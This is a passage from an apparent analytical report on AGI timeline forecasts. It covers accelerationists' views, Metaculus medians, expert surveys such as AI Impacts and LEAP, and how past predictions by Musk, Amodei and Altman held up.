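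Hyperbolic growth, like the AI 2027 team's superexponential curve, becomes infinite on a definite date, which would be the date of the singularity. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so there is no such date. Verdon told Fridman that he expected "one big exponential", in which success attracts more people and money, which bring more success.

An exponential still reaches any given level at some date, so someone could agree with Verdon that progress is exponential and expect AGI in 2027 or in 2060. His view is about what happens after human-level AI, which he doesn't expect to cause a sudden jump.

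Verdon also gave a practical reason for that. Many people worried about AI think that a human-level system would quickly learn to manipulate matter at the scale of atoms and build tiny robots. He had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter and had found it much harder than they assume. An AI has to learn how matter behaves by measuring it or running accurate simulations, and both take a lot of resources. He thinks that learning enough about the world to control it requires some minimum amount of computation and energy.

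Tadepalli has similar doubts about superintelligence in 2027, since he also expects slow data collection to hold AI back outside AI research. Slow data collection is a good reason to expect some delay between AGI and mastery of the physical world, but a weaker reason to expect AGI itself to be late, because an AI can learn to write software or keep accounts without taking physical measurements. Verdon also gave no figure for the minimum cost, which could be far below laboratories' costs today.

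### Why he avoids the word AGI

Verdon told Fridman that he disliked the term AGI because it makes human intelligence the standard for all intelligence. He compared giving it up to the discovery that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe. He had worked on AI for quantum computers, which in principle can represent things that no brain can, so he saw a machine that matches a person as just one of many possible kinds of intelligence.

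When Fridman asked whether Verdon's company, Extropic, might create AGI, Verdon talked instead about "anthropomorphic AI", meaning AI that resembles people. Extropic is trying to build computers that use the random motion of matter to do machine learning. Verdon thinks the nearest thing to a fully general AI would combine a human-like "synthetic scientist" with a physics-based AI that models the world accurately. His most ambitious milestone therefore depends on hardware that Extropic hopes to sell, and he gave Fridman no year for reaching it.

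He also distrusts numerical forecasts. Asked for the probability that AI kills most people, he said that the world was too chaotic for anyone to estimate it, since small uncertainties grow exponentially, and that people who could predict so well would be rich from trading shares. The same objection would apply equally to a median date for AGI.

Verdon's argument from chaos proves less than he thinks. Chaos makes next month's weather unpredictable, but averages over many years are much steadier, and forecasts of AGI rely mostly on such broad trends. Cotra's projections of computing prices and spending, for example, held up well. Verdon makes forecasts of this kind himself. In the same interview, he said he was optimistic about quantum computing, which he had worked on for years, over 10 to 15 years, or between the end of 2033 and the end of 2038.

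### The 2026 interview

By mid-2026 Verdon still did not treat AGI as a single event. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for the podcast Manifold, he calls AGI and the singularity a "coordinate singularity", a term from the physics of black holes. To a distant observer, an object falling towards a black hole seems to slow down and freeze at its edge. The object actually crosses the edge, and nothing special happens there. The apparent freeze comes from the observer's choice of coordinates. Verdon thinks human-level AI similarly looks like a break in history only because people measure intelligence against their own.

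He expects machines to master ordinary physical tasks next, then biology, then matter at the quantum scale, but he gives no years for these steps. He treated human-level AI as still ahead, said reaching it would be "just getting started", and thought the smartest people were still ahead of Anthropic's Mythos in many ways.

He did give a timeframe for energy efficiency. AI uses far more power than a brain, and he said that engineers would "for sure" close that gap, or get closer to closing it, over the next decade. He guessed that Mythos might need a megawatt to run, against 20 watts for a brain. On those figures, the gap is 50,000-fold, and closing it in ten years would require efficiency to double about every eight months. But he wasn't sure of the megawatt, and a cluster of that size would serve many users at once, so the true gap for one conversation is probably much smaller. The forecast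 is also almost impossible to miss, because any progress would count as getting "closer". And since it is about energy efficiency, it could come true whether or not AGI had arrived by then.

Verdon's theory of belief is a reason to be careful with any date an accelerationist offers. He uses the word "hyperstition" for an idea that helps to make itself true, and he told Hsu that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely. Someone who believed this might announce an early date for a wonderful AGI to help bring it about, in which case the date would be weak evidence of what they expected.

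Verdon's debates with people who fear AI have focused on whether to slow it down. In March 2023, he and bayeslord discussed AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen with Nathan Labenz, who argued for taking the risks seriously. The episode's chapters include "Equanimity amidst the singularity" and one on the hidden drawbacks of emphasising downsides. None is about when AGI might arrive, though the speakers may have mentioned it in passing during the debate, which lasted over two hours.

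### People who want automation sooner and expect it later

The clearest dates on the accelerating side come from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett founded it in 2025 after working at Epoch AI. That spring Erdil and Barnett compared their timelines on an Epoch AI podcast. Erdil's dates were the latest among Epoch's staff, and Barnett's were among the earliest.

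| Who and when | Milestone | Median wait | Year implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil, November 2023 | AI that can do any job that a person could do remotely | 40 years | 2063 |
| Erdil, spring 2025 | The same | About 30 years | About 2055 |
| Erdil, spring 2025 | Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years running | About 35 years | About 2060 |
| Barnett, spring 2025 | The same | 10 to 15 years | 2035 to 2040 |
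| Barnett, spring 2025 | Economic growth of 30% a year | 20 years or slightly more | 2045 or soon after |

Erdil's date for remote work refers to a form of AGI that excludes physical tasks, and it was about 24 years later than Lifland's April 2025 median for AGI. Growth is a different kind of milestone, because the economy might not take off even if AI could match people at everything. Barnett was only 70–80% sure that cheap human-level AI would lead to 30% growth, which is part of why his date for that growth is so late. His median for AI capable enough to cause it was 10 to 15 years away, or perhaps less.

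Erdil's main reason was that AI had improved fastest at skills that matter least to the economy. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages, and mathematics is one of perhaps hundreds of inputs to science, so if AI automated it, another input would soon limit progress. Most jobs depend on making a plan, carrying it out and changing it when something goes wrong. He saw no clear trend in AI's progress at these skills to extrapolate. Claude had taken about 72 hours to get through one cave in a Pokémon game, although it had read plenty of guides and could have told a human player what to do.

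He supported this with a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much effective computation, counting both hardware and better software, to go from the level of a decent club chess player to that of a world champion. Human brains don't differ by nearly that much. Erdil concluded that evolution never optimised people for chess, which left some far better than others and made the whole human range easy for machines to pass. By contrast, nearly everyone can use a fork or assemble furniture, which suggests that evolution has heavily optimised these skills and that machines will struggle to match them.

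Erdil called this a tendency with exceptions, and it supports late dates for robots better than late dates for office work. People vary widely in how well they organise a long project, so by his own reasoning evolution may not have optimised that skill much. Programmers' rapid adoption of coding agents since 2025 has also weakened his case for late dates in software. But Naam's data from inside OpenAI and Google fit Erdil's suspicion that ordinary work is harder than it looks.

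He had already brought his date for remote work forward by about eight years in 18 months, a drift of nearly −6. He said the most informative evidence was revenue, which he considered more objective than mathematics scores. In November 2023 he thought leading labs might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in a decade. By spring 2025 he expected them to reach that range in 2028 or 2029. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was already running at over $40 billion a year, so it had passed the lower end of his range in less than three years, sooner than he had expected even in 2025.

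Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way", since his dates kept moving in the same direction. Erdil answered that he hadn't updated often enough to suspect a bias. That was reasonable after one or two updates, though by then he had also underestimated progress in mathematics.

A person can want automation soon and still expect it late. Someone who thinks it will take 30 years has more reason to try to speed it up than someone who expects it in two. Erdil's company, Mechanize, sells environments for training and testing language models, and its customers include the top AI labs, according to its advertisement in the Manifold episode with Verdon. If models mainly lack practice at carrying out plans, the labs need such environments, and Mechanize is working to bring automation sooner than Erdil predicts.

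### Is near-term AGI an e/acc belief?

People often connect e/acc with short timelines because they group everyone who is building AI quickly under one name. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* notes that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the media described a fight between effective altruists who wanted to slow progress towards AGI and accelerationists who wanted to speed it up. That account makes a lab leader's early date look like an accelerationist prediction. Verdon, by contrast, told Hsu that every AI lab had been a "doomer lab" when he arrived in the Bay Area over three years earlier, with OpenAI concerned mainly with safety and Anthropic even more so.

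The e/acc label is loose, because the movement has no formal organisation and anyone can adopt the label. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes looking for reasons not to adopt it and finding none. Verdon describes Garry Tan of Y Combinator as a famous e/acc. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made his own version, d/acc, which Verdon sees as a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. Verdon also called Musk's 2026 pitch for SpaceX "straight up e/acc gospel", though in 2023 he had found Musk's support for regulating AI somewhat contradictory. Musk has given some of the earliest dates for AGI, but he was warning about AI long before e/acc existed.

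In a public Twitter conversation with bayeslord and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in March 2023, Verdon recalled that the founders had bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety (transcript on diyhpl.us, 2023). Opposing effective altruism and AI safety doesn't commit anyone to a year for AGI.

The best evidence that Verdon, the movement's founder, expects something dramatic soon is a remark he made while attacking Anthropic. He told Hsu that the company was obsessed with a "singleton" AI, one system powerful enough to dominate the rest, and seemed to be "on the edge of creating it". In Manifold's transcript, he is warning about concentrated power, which he considers the greatest danger from AI, and he names no year. An AI that could dominate all others would exceed most definitions of AGI. If he meant the remark literally, he was closer to the AI-risk forecasters' view of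 2026 than his talk of smooth exponentials suggests.

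## What do Metaculus and the expert surveys show?

Most of the dates above came from people who chose to speak publicly about AGI, many of whom know one another. Forecasting sites and surveys collect dates from hundreds or thousands of other people, most of whom don't run an AI company or promote a movement.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a scored record. On a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve over many years. Metaculus averages everyone's latest curves, and the community median is the date by which the averaged curve gives the event a 50% chance of having happened.

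The site's formula gives recent forecasts far more weight. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the nth gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,700 forecasters, the 55 who forecast most recently have about half of the total weight, and the most recent 130 have about 80%. This keeps forecasts last updated in 2021 from dominating the median, but it also lets the median move when different people forecast, even if nobody changed their mind.

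Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January, before GPT-3, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed in August. Both require a single unified system to pass every test, so a company can't qualify by combining a chess program with a chatbot.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
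| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Technical skill | Beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
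| Acting in a world | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a suitable robot body |

The general question is the only one that requires robotics. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with the same criteria. Its traders' average date was 2036, but the market was small, and an average is usually later than a median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

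### The two series

These medians come from copies of the Metaculus pages. The first row is approximate because its date is inferred from the number of forecasters.

| When read | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
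| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | August or September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The main source for the years before 2024 is a second-hand summary by Longterm Wiki, which collects material on AI risk. It reports that Metaculus' median fell from 50 years away to five after 2020. Five years matches the general question in February 2025, and 50 years would put the 2020 median at about 2070. If that is roughly right, the big move towards earlier dates happened before the readings in the table, and the general question has since stayed close to 2032 apart from a few months in early 2025.

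Those few months followed OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how these models made short timelines popular, before a period of scepticism later in 2025. Between February and August 2025, the general median moved more than two years later, a drift of nearly +5. The Metaculus question had 1,499 forecasters in February and 1,741 in August. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the 242 newcomers would have had about 95% of the weight. Many probably did, but the change in who was forecasting could still explain much of the swing.

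In early 2026 the mood reversed, and many experts began to say that an intelligence explosion was close. Between November and July, Metaculus' median date for the first general AI moved only eight or nine months earlier, about half as far as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had moved by April. Its median date for weakly general AI kept moving later.

### Why the weak date moved later while models improved

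The median date moved later partly because time passed. In late August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. By late July 2026 the question was still open, and interpolating between those points puts about 36% of the original probability on dates that had passed. Removing those dates and scaling up the rest would give a new median in 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so forecasters had, if anything, come to expect weakly general AI slightly sooner than the adjusted forecast implied.

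The Metaculus question was still unresolved in 2026, when a typical model could do far harder mathematics than the SAT's, because its tests date from January 2020. The Loebner competition last took place in 2019, so nobody awards its silver medal any more. The SAT test limits how many SAT papers a model can have in its training data. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly read more than ten, so a company would have to build one with deliberately restricted data. The Atari test requires a model to learn a game by playing it, and labs prefer to advertise their results on newer and harder benchmarks. No major lab seems to be running this set of tests, and a lab would gain little by doing so.

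The question can also be resolved by a credible statement from the developers that their system could pass, or by a ruling from the question's author and two AI experts. But the developers would have to make that claim, and the panel would have to decide how literally to take the SAT condition. A forecaster who thinks AI is already capable enough can still give a date in 2028 or later, because she is also predicting what developers and judges will do.

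Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median date for the general question moved about eight months earlier, while the median for the weak question moved ten months later. This narrowed the gap between them from more than five and a half years to about four. If forecasters had been losing confidence in AI, both dates should have moved later, and the date for the harder general question probably by more.

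Metaculus's own tests are uneven too. In the reading from about 2024, the median forecast was that the first superintelligent AI would follow weakly general AI by 42 months. Adding that to the October 2027 median for weakly general AI gives April 2031, more than a year before the median for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and different people answered each question. Even so, the forecasts suggest that superintelligence would exist before any AI met the criteria for general AI, perhaps because those criteria include assembling a model car, which robots might still be unable to do.

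Metaculus doesn't always explain the forecasters' reasons well. In October 2025 the most popular "key factor" on the weak question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, listed as something that would make AI come earlier. The second most popular was a joke about an AI going to art school in Vienna.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety, a smaller group of forecasters, took the Taiwan question more seriously. The team has a strong record on questions about geopolitics and technology, most of which resolve within a year. On 21 January 2023, eight of its members gave dates for AGI, using a definition based on Metaculus's. An AI had to pass an adversarial Turing test against someone who knew more than 95% of people do and could consult experts. There was no robotics test, and the group told its members to follow the spirit of the definition. Their forecasts depended heavily on whether China would blockade or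 invade Taiwan. They thought AGI by 2030 was about 20% more likely if it didn't, presumably because most of them expected a blockade or invasion to delay AI.

| | Late 2022 | January 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | | 31% |
| By late 2042 | 32% | More than 50% |
| By 2050 | | 63% |
| By 2100 | 73% | 81% |
| Median year | | 2041 |

Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of AGI by the early 2040s rose from about a third to more than half within months. Samotsvety (2023) described the earlier figures as "a bit lower", which is true of those for 2100 but understates this rise. The group said its members had thought longer about the arguments, including how far to discount them because people who worry about AI had selected them. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest models and had seen Microsoft negotiating to invest billions more in OpenAI. Some still gave weight to methods that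 estimate AI's arrival from how long people have been trying to build it, which tend to give later dates.

The group's median of 2041 is the average of its eight members' medians. Six were between 2034 and 2039, and the other two were 2050 and 2060, so the typical member's date was about three years earlier than the group's.

Samotsvety's latest forecast appears to be from January 2023. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) presents the 2023 figures, a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and 50% by 2041, as Samotsvety's view in January 2026. They predate GPT-4, and treating them as new makes it look as if the group, which had just moved its dates earlier, then kept them unchanged through three years of progress.

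80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives two reasons for caution about Samotsvety's forecasts. The members who took part may be more interested in AI than other good forecasters, as the group acknowledged, and skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to predicting an unprecedented technology decades ahead. Lifland, one of the AI-risk forecasters, was also a leader of the group, so its forecasts aren't fully independent of theirs.

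### What AI researchers say

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four surveys of people who publish AI research, as she recounts in the group's *FAQ*. The key question is when there will be a 50% chance of HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption.

| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
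| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two dates for HLMI in the 2022 row come from different sources. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest survey, gives 2059. Korzekwa and colleagues, in their write-up of the 2023 survey, describe 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous result, which implies 2060.

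The date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out during that time. It then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in 14 months, a drift of about −11. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared in those months and seem to have impressed researchers much more than the years of progress that led up to them. In the next 14 months the date moved another five years earlier, a drift of about −4.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so new wording can't explain the change. The 2023 survey invited authors from six leading conferences and journals instead of two, but this is unlikely to account for such a large change. Korzekwa and colleagues also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

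For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less in those venues than they used to. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner, as their employers do, the 2042 date is later than it would be if the survey had included more of them.

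The researchers answered in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3 and before programmers widely adopted coding agents. AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. Lifland's median in December 2024 was 2032, ten years earlier than the researchers' median, partly because HLMI also requires machines to do physical work.

### The same machines, half a century apart

The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet the forecast date for full automation was 104 years later than the date for HLMI in 2022,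 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024.

One possible explanation is that the second question includes the time needed to put AI to work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives this interpretation, arguing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable, and told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, in which case the date includes a delay that AI Impacts didn't intend to ask about.

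The preceding questions may also matter. People in the automation group first consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. This makes them picture the hardest cases, perhaps a priest or a diplomat, before they give a date for all occupations. People in the HLMI group have only the abstract phrase "every task", which is easier to imagine a machine achieving.

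Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether researchers really expected to have AI that could do everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations, even with AI doing the AI research. He suspected that they hadn't thought hard about what the world would be like after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily expected such a long delay. But they were drawn at random from the same group, so the typical researcher would probably have given inconsistent dates if asked both questions separately.

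The gap weakens any claim that "AI researchers expect AGI in 2042", since the same survey could be used to claim that they expect it in 2098. The movement between surveys is stronger evidence, because respondents answered the same questions each time and both dates moved earlier after 2022. The gap also halved in two years, which may mean that more researchers now think of HLMI as something that would take over their jobs.

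### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month. It also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what both groups said about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

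Here AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

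The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it excludes the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. This is an approximation because the figures are medians from many people, but 2057 is the better date to compare with a median from Kokotajlo or Metaculus.

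The experts also predicted what the panel would say, not what AI will be able to do. A majority of panellists might take years to agree that AGI existed, especially if they had to check every profession. The institute had trouble with this distinction in an earlier survey, which asked what share of panellists would later say that AI progress had been rapid. It reported the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. Critics including titotal objected, and according to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario by 2030.

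LEAP's date is surprisingly late compared with AI Impacts' date. LEAP's AGI needn't do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI has to do everything and be cheaper than a person. LEAP's experts also answered 16 months later, after more rapid progress. Both differences should have made LEAP's date earlier, but it was eight years later, or about 15 without the condition. Besides AI scientists, the panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress. The need for agreement also adds some delay, and the panel has tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

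The experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. So they put about 20 years between AI that can do a programmer's day of work and AI that can do almost everyone's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expect a feedback loop in AI research, put the gap at a few years at most. This disagreement is much larger than the one about how fast AI is currently improving.

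The experts also think AI could transform society without reaching AGI. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is a technology of the century and agriculture a technology of the millennium. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, while their other answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

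### A survey in which AGI may already exist

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It used a much weaker definition of AGI, which covered any system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The median answer was therefore around 2029 or 2030.

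The percentages could easily be off by ten points or more, because the sample of 103 is small and contributors to unreviewed papers could take part. They still show how much a looser definition matters, since researchers in the same field had predicted HLMI in 2042 less than two years earlier.

More than half (52.4%) thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Nearly all of the 46.6% who said AGI already existed or was at most two years away could be among those who didn't, so the two results may be consistent.

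## How have the predictions that came due fared?

None of the main forecasters' median dates for AGI has arrived yet, so nobody can score them directly. The earliest is Kokotajlo's 2027. A few other people gave earlier deadlines for AGI or something like it, and some of those have passed. There are far more claims about what AI would do within a year or two, but they are only indirect evidence about AGI.

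### Musk's dates

Elon Musk has been putting dates on AI that is smarter than people since at least 2020.

| When | AI smarter than any one person | AI smarter than all people combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2020 | "Vastly smarter than humans" in under five years (by July 2025) | |
| March 2024 | 2025 | By 2029 |
| April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | In five years (April 2029) |
| 2025 | Perhaps 2025, otherwise 2026 "for sure" | |
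| January 2026 | Possibly by the end of 2026, no later than 2027 | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | | In about five years (mid-2031) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | |
| September 2026 | Better in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 | |

Musk made the first prediction to The New York Times. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020), he added that it didn't mean "everything goes to hell in five years", only that things would get "unstable or weird". He posted the March 2024 dates on X (Inquirer, *Elon Musk*, 2024). He gave the April dates in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) described him as speeding up his forecast.

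The 2020 prediction came due in July 2025, and the two from 2024 came due at the end of 2025. On any ordinary reading, all three were wrong. At the end of 2025, the best AI could reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but no model had completed more than about 73% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. The pseudonymous writer jessicata, who reviews AI predictions on LessWrong every year, graded the claim about 2025 "mostly false" because such uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

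Musk's 2025 prediction was bolder. He was sure that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", would come by the end of 2026. That deadline has not passed, but he effectively withdrew the prediction in August. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* reported a post in which he gave the end of 2027 instead.

Between April 2024 and August 2026, Elon Musk's predicted date for AI that surpasses any one person moved two years later, a drift of roughly +0.8 years per year. His date for AI that surpasses everyone combined drifted by almost exactly +1 year per year. He put it five years away in April 2024, five years away when he spoke to Larry Fink of BlackRock at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, and about five years away in his July 2026 interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

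Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk made the same prediction again with a later date, and that his forecasts err in whichever direction helps his companies' share prices. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against both the 2024 and the 2026 versions and got no reply. The charge of repetition is fair for the 2024 and January 2026 statements, which use almost the same words. It is less fair for the August statement, which excludes physical work but requires AI to be superhuman at everything else. Musk gave 2027 as the outer limit in January and as the date in August. In September he allowed for another year, as Mehta (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.

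### AI that writes the code

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He thought it might be writing essentially all code in twelve months, by March 2026.

He didn't make clear whose code he meant. Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, charitably assumed that he meant Anthropic's own, and concluded in October 2025 that the figure wasn't true even there (*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs*). A reader of jessicata's review doubted that this assumption was the charitable one, since AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that do routine work.

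Data for the whole industry is poor. Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, gave Amodei an F when The Information asked it. Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, even when the result is unfavorable to the company that made it. One AI start-up founder told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of the code for the visible parts of websites and apps.

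The share of Anthropic's code written by AI kept rising. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs the coding agent Claude Code, hadn't written any code for more than two months. According to Vibe Code HQ, Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Amodei was therefore right that the share would rise, but his prediction was too early, probably by most of a year, even for his own company.

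But when AI writes a large share of the code, productivity rises much less than that share suggests. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines a week, and AI then adds 9,000 lines that are each worth a tenth as much. AI writes 90% of her code, but she produces only 1.9 times as much value. Redwood Research guessed that having AI write 90% of the code at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive, largely for this reason.

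METR (2026) lists ways in which code volume could overstate what Anthropic's researchers gain from AI. AI may write twice as many lines as a person would for the same job. It may speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would otherwise have written and that is worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. Researchers may also write code that does nothing for their research because coding with AI is fun. One of METR's calculations, which allowed for AI helping most with low-stakes code, still gave a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7. Anthropic put the gain to its research as a whole at "well short of" twofold when it described Mythos Preview.

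Amodei made his claim while talking about jobs, so he probably meant economically useful code, and jessicata judged the claim "false in the relevant sense" for this reason. His forecast was too early even though he was looking only six months ahead, at work his own company does, with better information than almost anyone. That is a reason for caution about his other dates.

### Agents in the workforce

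In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" that year. Because he said only that this might happen, the claim about joining the workforce is hard to prove wrong. The claim about company output is the more important one.

The evidence varies widely by occupation. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer on someone's behalf, and showed it booking a trip in the launch demonstration. Such general assistants struggled to find many users, as AI 2027 had predicted. Coding agents did much better. By September, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

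Agents arguably came into regular use in one profession in 2025. There is little sign that they changed what companies in general produced that year, and a METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers in early 2025. Altman was at least more careful than some others. One popular X user predicted that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

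### What the scorecards count

jessicata's review covers 11 predictions about 2025 that people made in 2023, 2024 or 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false or probably false. Eight of the nine failures expected too much of AI. The exception was her own, from 2023, that language models would probably still fail at a type of word puzzle that people find easy.

She calls her list a convenience sample. She prefers specific predictions, especially about the near future, because she can check them sooner. She points out that people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect something striking to happen. The list therefore shows that striking short-range predictions usually overshoot, but not how often AI forecasters in general do.

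The grades also treat very different failures alike:

- An X user predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions. The best model scored 37.2%.
- Another predicted that a model as good as o3 would fit on fairly modest hardware by the third quarter. DeepSeek released one in the fourth.
- Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None did, but one failure isn't enough to show that a 60% forecast was wrong.

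Only Marcus's prediction was fully correct. He said no single system would solve more than four of the challenges that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on.

One of the failed predictions was about AGI itself. Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as well as he could. By 2025 he was saying AGI would more likely than not come in 2026.

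AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by 4 September. The only one that had come true was Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 that summer, enough for a gold medal. The four misses were Musk's, Amodei's and Altman's claims about 2025 and a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that people should stop training radiologists.

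It is easy to read too much into the Ledger's 20% success rate. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", two of its four misses are also on jessicata's list, and Hinton's prediction dates from before the period this report covers. The rule for judging Hinton is also doubtful, because he said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but the site counted the number of radiologists. That number grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which shows that AI hadn't replaced them but not which was better at reading scans.

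The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a larger and better record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, which the next edition grades. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. The report grades its own predictions and chooses a wide range of subjects, but it also has to publish a full set every year, even when there is nothing dramatic to predict. If the Ledger's forecasters had the same 48% chance of being right, they would still get at most one of five predictions right about a fifth of the time.

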